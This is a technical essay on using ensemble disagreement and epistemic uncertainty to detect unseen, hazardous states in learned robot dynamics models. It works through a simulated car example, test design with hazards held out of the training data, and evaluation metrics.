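# Detecting unseen states in learned dynamics models through epistemic uncertainty

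## What a dynamics model can and cannot know about states it has not seen

A dynamics model is a function, learned from data, that predicts a system's next state, or a probability distribution over next states, from its current state and an action. Robot controllers use such models to compare actions before taking any of them. Many researchers now call them world models, though the term's meaning varies. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models* that reinforcement-learning researchers often mean only a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while others mean a general-purpose simulator.

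A dynamics model is trained on transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, and the state that followed. Dangerous transitions are the most likely to be missing from the training data, because recording them requires damaging something. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm playing Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall never occur in the training data. The paper addresses this by using the model's epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. If this uncertainty is high wherever data are missing, the robot can use it to detect unfamiliar states before reaching them.

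### A car that never enters the edge of its world

Seo and colleagues also use a much simpler system, a simulated car in a plane. Its state is three numbers: a position $(p_x, p_y)$ in metres and a heading $\theta$. The car always moves at 1 metre per second. Every 0.05 seconds the controller picks an action $a$, which is to turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second or to go straight. The true rule is

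$$p_x' = p_x + 0.05\cos\theta, \qquad p_y' = p_y + 0.05\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.05\,a.$$

Each step therefore moves the car 5 centimetres and turns it by at most 3.6 degrees. The hazard is the region where $|p_y| > 0.6$, which forms one strip along the upper edge of the plane and another along the lower. None of the 1,000 drives in the training data enters this region.

If the car is at $p_y = 0.58$ and pointing straight at the upper strip, the next step takes it to 0.63 whatever the action. No training drive contains that step, or any step that starts inside the strip. A model trained on those drives will still return a prediction for these steps.

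### Extrapolation without a warning

A neural network's prediction for an unseen state depends on how the network continues the pattern it has fitted. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, the region the training data can come from. They studied feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Outside the training data, these networks' predictions quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved this for idealised two-layer networks of infinite width. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line fitted to the out-of-range predictions always had a coefficient of determination above 0.99.

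Extrapolating in a straight line is correct when the true rule is linear, and the network provably learns such a rule everywhere if the training data spread out in all directions. When Xu and colleagues restricted the training data to some directions, or held one input constant, the error outside the data became much larger.

The car's dynamics have a part of each kind. Its next position depends linearly on its present position, so a network has a fair chance of extending that part of the rule correctly into the strip. The next position also depends on the sine of the heading. If the drives had covered headings only up to 60 degrees, and the network extrapolated in a straight line from there using the sine's slope at 60 degrees, it would predict an upward speed of 1.39 metres per second at 120 degrees. The true upward speed is 0.87 metres per second, and the car's total speed is only 1.

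Nothing in the output distinguishes the bad prediction from the good one, since both are just three numbers. Engineers can also train the network to predict a variance, but they fit it to the scatter in the training transitions, and no data constrain it elsewhere. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, cites Valdenegro-Toro and Mori's 2022 finding that such variance estimates are unreliable away from the training data, where regression models often output a constant. Classifiers' confidence scores can fail in the same way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that an image classifier got wrong while assigning its answers probabilities of 83% and 88%.

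### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a formula that separates them

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the process and epistemic when it comes from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both questions, but they can look up the word in a dictionary and have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

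A single probability hides the difference. Take a coin known to be fair, and another whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely. The probability of heads is one half for both. To tell the two situations apart, one has to keep the candidate explanations separate and look at how much they differ. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, do this for learned transition dynamics with the law of total variance. Let $w$ stand for one candidate model among those the data leave open, with a mean prediction $\mu_w(s,a)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_w^2(s,a)$. For one component of the next state $s'$,

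$$\operatorname{Var}[s' \mid s,a] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\sigma_w^2(s,a)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\!\left[\mu_w(s,a)\right]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the average noise variance that the candidates predict, and the epistemic term is the variance of their mean predictions. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance is 1/4 for both coins. All of it is aleatoric for the fair coin, while for the unknown coin 1/6 is aleatoric and 1/12 is epistemic. When the state has several components, covariance matrices replace the variances, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) sets out.

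At the edge of the strip, two equally credible models might predict the car's next $p_y$ as 0.63 and 0.53, each with a noise standard deviation of one centimetre. The formula then gives an aleatoric variance of 0.0001 and an epistemic variance of 0.0025, twenty-five times as much. In practice, engineers usually train an ensemble of networks and use their disagreement to estimate the epistemic term.

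The formula is exact, but people apply it to imprecise estimates. *Position* describes experiments in which estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detected out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) about as well as epistemic ones did. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many distinct quantities. They object in particular to the idea, which they find in an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, that epistemic uncertainty reliably rises for out-of-distribution inputs. A model's uncertainty is a property of its own predictive distribution and is not guaranteed to match the model's error.

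The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that shrinks with more data, also needs to specify where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two inputs. All the training data come from input 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At input 1 the label equals a hidden bit, which has no effect at input 0. The uncertainty about input 1 is all epistemic. It stays at one bit however many samples arrive from input 0, but a single observation at input 1 removes it.

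If the physics in the strip could differ from the physics elsewhere, another million safe drives would not reduce the uncertainty about it. A small amount of data from the strip barely helps either. Young shows that when a share $\eta$ of the samples comes from the neglected input, the total number needed to reduce the uncertainty grows as $1/\eta$. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 transitions, a dataset of 10,000 will usually contain no examples of it.

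The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model's inputs. If the car's model receives the position but not the heading, the next position could lie anywhere on a circle of radius 5 centimetres. More drives would not narrow that down, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Adding the heading removes the scatter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap along one feature but can be separated once a second is added. They also note that a richer input makes the model harder to fit and so raises epistemic uncertainty. Even the coin toss is random only by convention. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance. If the only cue to a hazard, such as a patch of ice, is missing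 from the inputs, the hazard looks like noise when it occurs in the training data, and a detector has no sign of it when it does not.

### States as a few numbers, and states learned from images

In a low-dimensional state model, the designer chooses the inputs and each has a plain meaning, so an engineer can plot the uncertainty over the whole state space and compare it with a plot of the data. Even in this easy setting, uncertainty is not always highest where data are scarcest. Depeweg and colleagues compared the two for the wet-chicken, a two-dimensional test problem, using 7,500 transitions from random exploration. The data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but the epistemic uncertainty peaked in the top right. This is because an agent that crosses the upper boundary is thrown back to the bottom of the space, and this abrupt jump takes more data to learn than the simple bounce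 at the lower boundary.

A latent world model learns its state from observations, usually images, instead of using such a list of inputs. An encoder compresses the observations into a vector called the latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The car of Seo and colleagues uses a model of this kind, which reduces a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, to a latent state of 544 numbers. It is hard to check what information the compression keeps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that the encoder may discard information about a hazard, or may give the same latent state to two situations that differ in safety.

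Seo and colleagues trained a model on images of a car that never entered a rectangular failure region, then had it predict the result of actions leading into that region. In the predicted images, the car jumped out of the rectangle to a safe spot. This predicted state was familiar, so checking only whether it resembled the training data would not have revealed the error. They therefore measure uncertainty on the latent state and the action together.

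### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous are three different things

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of departure from the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to outcomes stays the same, as when the car enters the strip and the equations of motion still hold. Under concept shift, the inputs are familiar but the rule has changed. If the steering wears out so that the same command turns the car half as much, the position, heading and action still look as they did in training, so an uncertainty estimate computed from them alone cannot reflect the change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same problem with a coin: someone estimates its bias from many tosses and reports a narrow interval, and then the coin is replaced with another. The evidence of a changed rule is the prediction residual, the difference between the predicted and observed next state,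 which is available only after the step.

Neither kind of shift is necessarily dangerous. In another version of the car task, with an obstacle in the middle, the area beyond the edge of the training region is unfamiliar but safe. Seo and colleagues had to switch off the uncertainty penalty there by hand, using the car's true position, so that their system would not penalize successful escapes. The combinations below are all possible for the car.

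| Situation | Inputs unfamiliar? | Prediction wrong? | Outcome dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car enters the strip, and the model has carried the motion rule over correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car leaves the training region where there is nothing to hit | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Steering has worn to half strength in a well-travelled area | No | Yes | Depends on what lies ahead |
| Car drives at an obstacle that the training data include | No | No | Yes |

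### The partition into known and unknown

The idea of dividing a system's states into known and unknown is older than neural dynamics models. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trace it to E3 and R-MAX, early reinforcement-learning algorithms for agents that explore as they learn. Such an agent has reason to visit unknown states, but an agent in offline reinforcement learning has reason to avoid them, because it must learn from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more.

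Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair known if one can guarantee that the learned distribution over next states is within a distance $\alpha$ of the true one. In their modified model, every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state named HALT with a large negative reward, so a policy trained in the model learns to avoid these pairs. They note that a model may be accurate at a pair labeled unknown, because the label depends on what one can guarantee. Seo and colleagues go further and treat high-uncertainty transitions as failures to avoid, like collisions.

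### From missing data to an avoided hazard

That step relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail separately. The first is that the models disagree about a transition when there are no data on it, the second is that the detector raises a flag when they disagree, and the third is that the system avoids the hazard when the flag is raised.

Models can agree where they have no data. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-input problem, where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all eight networks converged on the same hedged prediction. This result does not transfer directly to the car, since it holds when the training objective singles out one best prediction at the point in question. An ensemble trained on one fixed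 dataset is closer to Young's opposite case, in which many solutions fit equally well and the networks continue to disagree. The size of that disagreement, however, reflects the scale of the networks' random initial weights, which is a design choice.

Models can also disagree about an unseen state by too little to raise a flag. They differ a little on familiar transitions too, so the threshold has to be above most of those differences to avoid constant false alarms. Suppose the car's models differ by 3 centimetres in tight turns that the training data cover, and by 2 centimetres in the strip. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the turns will also fail to flag the strip.

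A flag can also come too late to be useful. At 1 metre per second and 1.25 radians per second, the car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car pointing straight at the upper strip must start turning before it passes $p_y = -0.2$. A flag at $p_y = 0.58$ comes about three quarters of a second too late. The gap in the data helps a little, because a drive that stays out of the strips can contain states where the car can no longer avoid them only in its final moments. The unfamiliar region therefore begins well before the strips do.

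## Designing a test with the hazard left out of the training data

To test whether a detector flags a hazard absent from its model's training data, researchers have to leave one out deliberately. They choose a hazard that they themselves can recognise, train the model without it, and check whether the model's uncertainty rises there. The result depends heavily on how they exclude the hazard and what they compare it with.

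### From a definition to a score

Testers should define the hazard from ground truth, such as the simulator's true state or a person's label, and never from the model under test. Seo and colleagues defined the two hazardous strips by the car's true position, although the model receives only images. They also used the true dynamics to compute every state from which the car can no longer avoid failure. A tester needs both the strips, where harm occurs, and this larger set, where it is already too late to prevent it.

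A simulator does not always behave as its settings indicate, so relying on them can lead to mistakes about what the training data contains. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They found that the original code attached friction to the wrong kind of object, so every contact between pusher and block in the training data was frictionless despite the friction setting.

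Next, the tester removes the hazard, preferably by deleting every trajectory that crosses the strip. If the tester deletes only the steps inside the strip, the approach stays in the data, so the detector treats it as familiar and raises any flag later. The hazard must also be absent from every other dataset used to build the detector, including those used to train the encoder and ensemble and to set the threshold.

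Leakage can still occur after this step. Consecutive states of the car are so close together that a random split of single transitions would give almost every test transition a near-copy in the training set. Video has the same problem. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) cuts its routine training footage into 25-frame clips that start five frames apart, so neighbouring clips share 20 frames. It avoids leakage by splitting the data by whole scenes, with 700 for training and 150 for validation.

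Testers who use a model that someone else trained may not know what data it was trained on. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluation episodes may overlap with the pretraining data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a method for correcting the size of a robot model's uncertainty. On the publicly released model, the method brought every estimate into the target band, but on a model trained without the test episodes, it succeeded in only 17 of 36 cases. Other differences between the two models may have contributed, but a tester who had tried only the released one would have concluded that the method worked. Khan and Šiljak set aside 1,000 of their 9,000 episodes because the official validation set had only 21 episodes and also supplied the goals for planning tests.

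The tester then trains the model and scores each held-out transition from its state and action alone. Afterwards, the tester gives each transition three labels: whether the training data contain anything close to it, how large the prediction residual was, and whether it was hazardous. It also helps to train a second model with the hazard left in. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink when data are added, so if the second model's score in the strip is just as high, something other than missing data probably caused the first model's high score.

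### Five ways to leave a hazard out

Many detection benchmarks for reinforcement learning do not leave out a hazard. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) describe earlier benchmarks that add sensor noise or change gravity. They call a change to the observations a sensory anomaly and a change to the dynamics a semantic anomaly. A car that drives into a strip it has never visited is neither, because the environment is the same and only the car's position is new. Testing whether a model detects this case requires leaving the strip out of the training data.

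The simplest gap to leave in the training data is a forbidden region of state space, like the car's two strips. The tester knows exactly where the region is and can compare it with a map of the model's uncertainty. However, every state in the strips is both unfamiliar and dangerous, so the tester can't tell which property produced a high score. The model may also apply the motion rule correctly inside the strips, in which case the test provides no evidence that uncertainty can be used to detect wrong predictions.

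Training only on safe demonstrations leaves out every kind of failure. Seo and colleagues include a baseline trained this way in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three and the top block must land on the bottom one. This design is useful for testing whether a detector can work when no failure data is available. But successful demonstrations also leave out clumsy, harmless movements. A detector that flagged everything unlike a demonstration would catch the failures but also interrupt a lot of safe work, and a test on failures alone would miss these false alarms.

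A third design adds a few random runs to many safe ones. Seo and colleagues used 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones for the version of the car task with an obstacle in the middle. The experts avoided the obstacle and every state from which a collision was inevitable, while the random drives could hit it. The hazard is therefore rare in the data rather than absent, which is probably closer to most real datasets. Success here shows that uncertainty helps where data are sparse. It should count as detecting an unseen hazard only if someone has checked that none of the 50 random drives contains a collision.

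Researchers can also withhold whole environments. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of small grid worlds or video-game levels and tested them on new ones. The rules and the danger, lava, were the same in training and test. This design tests whether a warning signal carries over to new arrangements of a known danger, but not whether it responds to an unknown kind of danger. Their signal also came from an ensemble of value functions, which estimate future reward, rather than from a dynamics model.

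Recorded human behaviour sometimes leaves out the hazard unintentionally. Public driving datasets contain almost no collisions, partly because the recorded drivers resolve most conflicts in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* points out that dangerous situations do appear in such data, but nearly always end safely. This makes the test harder than one where the training data excludes a forbidden region, because a model that has seen many closing gaps end safely has evidence for its wrong prediction and may be confident in it.

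The study takes 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents and starts each prediction about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the collision. People then check whether the generated video contains a crash. Existing models usually failed to produce one. This test measures wrong predictions and involves no uncertainty score. If one were added, a high value would be hard to interpret, because an accident recording can differ from the training data in several ways, including the camera and the driving. *ReSim* (2025) notes that driving models also hallucinate when given actions that expert drivers do not take.

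### Controls

Each alternative explanation for a high score needs its own comparison. To distinguish a response to danger from a response to unfamiliarity, the test needs unfamiliar states that are harmless. For the car, one could remove a second pair of strips from the data, at the left and right edges, where there is nothing to hit. If the detector flags these as often as the hazardous strips, it detects novelty rather than danger. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend comparing the uncertainty in benign unfamiliar states with the uncertainty just before a safety violation.

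Recordings can provide this control too. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* includes 50 collision-free clips from the same collection as its accident videos, so the look of the footage alone cannot explain a difference between the two sets. In simulation, the appearance can be changed without changing the physics. When Khan and Šiljak changed only the lighting, ensemble disagreement rose more than for any physical change they tried.

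Familiar but difficult states, such as the car's tight turns, test whether the detector wrongly flags known states as unseen. A detector that distinguishes the hazard from easy straight driving could still fail to distinguish it from tight turns, so the tester should report results for straight driving and turns separately.

How the tester labels difficult cases can change which detector scores better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares two detectors for image classifiers. One was 27.54% worse than the other when all familiar images counted as in-distribution, and 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the true labels. Across 18 experiments with images from new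 classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. Both papers concern classifiers, but the same problem arises for a dynamics model whenever a test treats unfamiliar states as a substitute for wrong predictions.

The test also needs to control for the amount of motion. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement rose with the distance the block moved, with a rank correlation of 0.57. A hazard that makes things move faster could therefore raise the score even if the detector did not respond to its novelty. When they compared steps with similar displacement, the correlation between friction and disagreement changed from −0.095 to +0.007, so the apparent effect of friction vanished. They also ran every condition in pairs, with the same starting state and actions, and confirmed that the two runs matched until the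 change.

### Why the score must not choose the test states

The uncertainty score is a convenient way to decide which test states count as unfamiliar, especially when the state is a learned vector that nobody can read. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) used it in *Biased Dreams* to choose starting points for imagined rollouts. For each task and training run, they labelled the ten states with the highest ensemble disagreement out-of-distribution and the ten with the lowest in-distribution. They wanted to see how rollouts develop from such states, and they cited earlier evidence that disagreement detects unfamiliar transitions.

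Using the same procedure to test the detector would be circular. It puts the higher-scoring states in the "unfamiliar" group and the lower-scoring states in the "familiar" group, so even random scores would separate the two perfectly. It also hides the most important failures. If all the car's models agree on a wrong prediction in the strip, the strip gets a low score and never enters the unfamiliar group. The test has to group states by something the detector does not compute, such as the car's true position or its distance from the nearest training drive.

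### What the numbers mean

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard detection rate | Share of hazardous transitions that the detector flags | How often it flags anything else |
| False-alarm rate | Share of familiar transitions that it wrongly flags | Flags on harmless unfamiliar states |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate | Which of the two errors is more common or more costly |
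| AUROC | Chance that a random hazardous transition scores higher than a random control, with ties counting half | Performance at the threshold in use |
| Rank correlation with error | Agreement between the order by uncertainty and the order by prediction error, from −1 to 1 | Whether the errors are dangerous |
| Warning time | Time from the first flag to the last moment at which the system can avoid the hazard | How many false alarms came before |

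AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose 5% of the controls (the tight turns) score higher than every hazardous transition, and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC is then 0.95, but the detector catches no hazards at any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

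The rank correlation between disagreement and error can mislead when predictions from different rollout depths are pooled. Both tend to grow with depth, and Khan and Šiljak found that the step count alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did. Computing the correlation separately at each depth removes this effect.

Warning time should be measured to the point when the harm becomes unavoidable, not to when it occurs. If the car is heading straight for the upper strip and its last chance to turn is at $p_y = -0.2$, a flag at $p_y = -0.4$ comes one second before the strip but leaves only 0.2 seconds to react. Kenton and colleagues tested predictions of a catastrophe within one step and within ten. In their video game, an agent that jumps towards lava cannot change course in mid-air, so a correct prediction one step ahead comes too late to save it. Nasvytis and colleagues instead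 report how many time steps a detector needs to detect an anomaly after it begins.

Papers also differ on which class they call positive. For Kenton and colleagues, the positive class is a coming catastrophe, so a false positive is a false alarm. Seo and colleagues use "false positive" in two senses. Where they discuss the threshold, it means a familiar transition that the detector flags. In their results tables, the positive class is "safe", so it means an unsafe state that passes as safe. Their false-positive rate of 0.561 for a threshold set too high therefore means that the system missed 56% of the unsafe states. Converting each paper's error rates into missed hazards and false alarms lets a reader compare them correctly.

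### How rare hazards change the meaning of a flag

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazardous transitions and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It monitors 10,000 transitions, of which 1% are hazardous and the rest are familiar and harmless. It flags 95 of the 100 hazardous transitions and 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%.$$

At the car's 20 steps per second, 10,000 transitions last a little over eight minutes, so the false flags average about one per second.

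If half the transitions in the test set were hazardous, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. If only one transition in 1,000 were hazardous, that share would fall to about 2%. Balanced accuracy is 0.95 in all three cases, and AUROC would also stay the same, because neither metric depends on how common the hazard is. For half the flags to be right at a hazard rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. A test report should therefore state the hazard rate expected in use and the share of flags that would be right at that rate.

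### Scoring recorded data and letting the system act

All of these measures can be computed offline, by having the detector rate a fixed set of transitions. In a closed-loop test, the system acts on the detector's flags, so the flags affect which states it meets next. The two kinds of test can disagree. Two versions of the safety monitor of Seo and colleagues had balanced accuracies of 0.930 and 0.929, but kept the car safe in 93.8% and 76.9% of runs. The weaker version let 12.3% of unsafe states pass as safe, against 2.8% for the other, but its balanced accuracy was almost as high because it rejected fewer safe states.

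A detector can miss hazards more often during planning than in offline scoring, because the planner searches for actions with high predicted reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a high reward for driving through the strip, and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each such plan. If the planner considers 20 of them, the chance that the detector misses at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 plans it is over 99%. The planner then picks a plan the detector missed, because it has the highest predicted reward.

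Evidence is mixed on how strongly planners exploit a model's errors. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tracked a gradient-based planner over up to 90 optimisation steps in a simulated maze, and the extra steps mainly improved the model's score for the plan, not the result of executing it. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that drawing more samples still let the search exploit a single model's errors. However, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that planners predicted with the return they received, and found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling led to more exploitation than sampling alone, although every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon. Offline results may therefore overstate a detector's performance more for some planners than for others.

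A closed-loop failure can also be unrelated to the detector. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) divides a planner's failure rate into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate any planner could reach with the same model, cost function and computing budget, and search error is the rest. To measure what a detector contributes, a tester should therefore keep the model, planner and budget fixed and run the system from the same starting states with the detector on and off. The comparison should include completed tasks as well as accidents, since a car that stops at every flag will avoid the strip but may complete few tasks.

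## Training an ensemble and measuring its disagreement

The usual way to estimate a dynamics model's epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and measure how far their predictions differ for the same state and action. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) developed the method for general prediction problems in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) applied it to dynamics models in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their algorithm, PETS, plans the movements of simulated robots. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter on an ensemble of dynamics models in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. The filter is trained to avoid states and actions where the epistemic part of the prediction's entropy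 exceeds a threshold.

### Training the members

Each member of the ensemble takes a state and an action and returns two numbers for every component of the next state, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Together they define a Gaussian distribution. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed next states. For one component with observed value $y$, this is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2(s,a) + \frac{\big(y-\mu(s,a)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma^2(s,a)} + \text{constant}.$$

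The second term penalises errors more when the predicted variance is small. The first term stops the network from lowering its loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. If the network's errors are typically 0.2, the loss without the constant is −1.11 for a predicted variance of 0.04, −0.30 for 0.01 and 0.02 for 1. The loss is lowest at 0.04, the square of the error, so the network learns the size of the noise in its training data.

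Chua and colleagues also have their networks predict the change in the state instead of the next state, and give them each angle as its sine and cosine. Both details matter for extrapolation. With the sine and cosine as inputs, the car's next position is a linear function of the network's inputs, which is the kind of function ReLU networks extrapolate most reliably.

Chua and colleagues found that the predicted variance occasionally fell to zero or grew towards infinity at unseen states, where no data constrain it. They therefore bounded it smoothly between the lowest and highest values that the network predicts on the training data. A disagreement score that uses the predicted variances needs a similar safeguard, as a numerical example below shows.

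The members also have to differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights and show it the data in a different random order. Chua and colleagues also give each member its own bootstrap resample, $N$ transitions drawn with replacement from a dataset of $N$. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse.

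Resampling probably matters less than it seems to for detecting an unseen hazard, because no resample can contain a transition that the dataset lacks. It could help more with rare hazards. If the dataset contains exactly one transition of some kind, there is an 89% chance that some of five members train on it and others do not.

A latent world model complicates this procedure because its encoder and dynamics model train together. The next latent state, which an ensemble of such models would have to predict, therefore keeps changing during training. Seo and colleagues instead train one world model, freeze it, and then train a separate ensemble of small five-layer networks to predict its next latent state. They acknowledge that this ensemble may not faithfully capture the world model's own uncertainty. All its members also depend on the same encoder, so if the encoder discards the visual cue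 to a hazard, no member can use it.

### Turning several predictions into one score

Suppose an ensemble has $K$ members, and member $k$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for one component of the next state. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine the members into an equally weighted mixture and use its total variance, which includes noise. The total variance works as an error bar, but a detector that used it would give high scores to familiar but noisy states.

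The simplest measure of disagreement keeps only the spread of the means around their average $\bar\mu$:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\left(\mu_k-\bar\mu\right)^2 .$$

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses this variance to reward an agent for visiting states where its models' predictions differ. When the state has several components, one can add their variances only after putting them on a common scale, since metres and radians are not comparable.

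Kidambi and colleagues instead use the largest distance between any two members' predictions to decide which state-action pairs are unknown:

$$d_{\max} = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert .$$

A single outlying member is enough to raise this score. That makes the detector more cautious, but one badly trained network can cause false alarms everywhere.

Unlike $V$ and $d_{\max}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence takes account of the members' predicted variances. It is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all members predict the same noisy distribution, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) shows that this quantity equals the information about the true dynamics expected from observing the next state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration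 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same result for ensembles of probabilistic networks.

The ordinary (Shannon) entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed form, so Shyam and colleagues replace it with the Rényi entropy of order 2, $H_2 = -\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx$, which does have one. The result is the Jensen-Rényi divergence (JRD). Seo and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\right]+\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \ln D_{ii},$$

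$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\Phi_{ij}|}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\Delta_{ij}^{\top}\Phi_{ij}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}\right),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\mu_i-\mu_j,\quad \Phi_{ij}=\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is now the vector of means that member $i$ predicts and $\Sigma_i$ is its covariance matrix. $D_{ij}$ measures how much the predictions of members $i$ and $j$ overlap.

### Three members and three situations

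Take a state with one component and an ensemble of three members, each of which predicts a noise variance of 0.04. All their variances are equal, so the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{0.16}\right)\right].$$

At a familiar state, the ensemble members predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. They disagree more at an unseen state, where they predict 0.2, 1.5 and 2.6. At another unseen state they agree closely, predicting 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02, but the true next value is −3.

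| Measure | Familiar | Unseen, members differ | Unseen, members agree | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.047 | 1.002 | 0.040 | Adds the predicted noise in full |
| Variance of the means | 0.0067 | 0.962 | 0.00027 | Ignores predicted noise, but noisy training data can raise it |
| Maximum pairwise distance | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.04 | As for the variance of the means |
| JRD | 0.079 | 1.098 | 0.0033 | Measures disagreement relative to predicted noise |

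All four measures separate the first unseen state from the familiar one. The variance of the means rises 144-fold, the maximum distance 12-fold and the JRD 14-fold.

At the second unseen state, the average prediction is wrong by 4, or 20 standard deviations of the predicted noise, yet every score is lower than at the familiar state. Any threshold low enough to flag this state would flag the familiar state too. All four scores depend only on the members' predictions, which are nearly identical here, so a more refined measure of their disagreement would not help.

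### Does the variance of the means include noise?

Researchers disagree on whether the variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty alone. Seo and colleagues call it "total uncertainty" and argue that it mixes aleatoric noise with epistemic uncertainty. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) uses it as the epistemic term. The law of total variance supports the second view, since the formula for the variance of the means does not include the members' noise variances.

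Noise in the training data can still affect how much the members' means disagree. If members estimate a mean from independent samples of $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$, their estimates vary by about $\sigma^2/n$. This variance is epistemic uncertainty, but it depends on the noise as well as on the amount of data. A state with 100 observations and a noise variance of 4 would get the same score as a state with one observation and a noise variance of 0.04. When the members are close together and predict equal noise, the JRD is roughly the variance of their means divided by twice the noise variance. Here that is $1/(2n)$, which depends only on the amount of data. I think this is the best argument for using the JRD to find gaps in the data, though it assumes that the members have learned the noise correctly.

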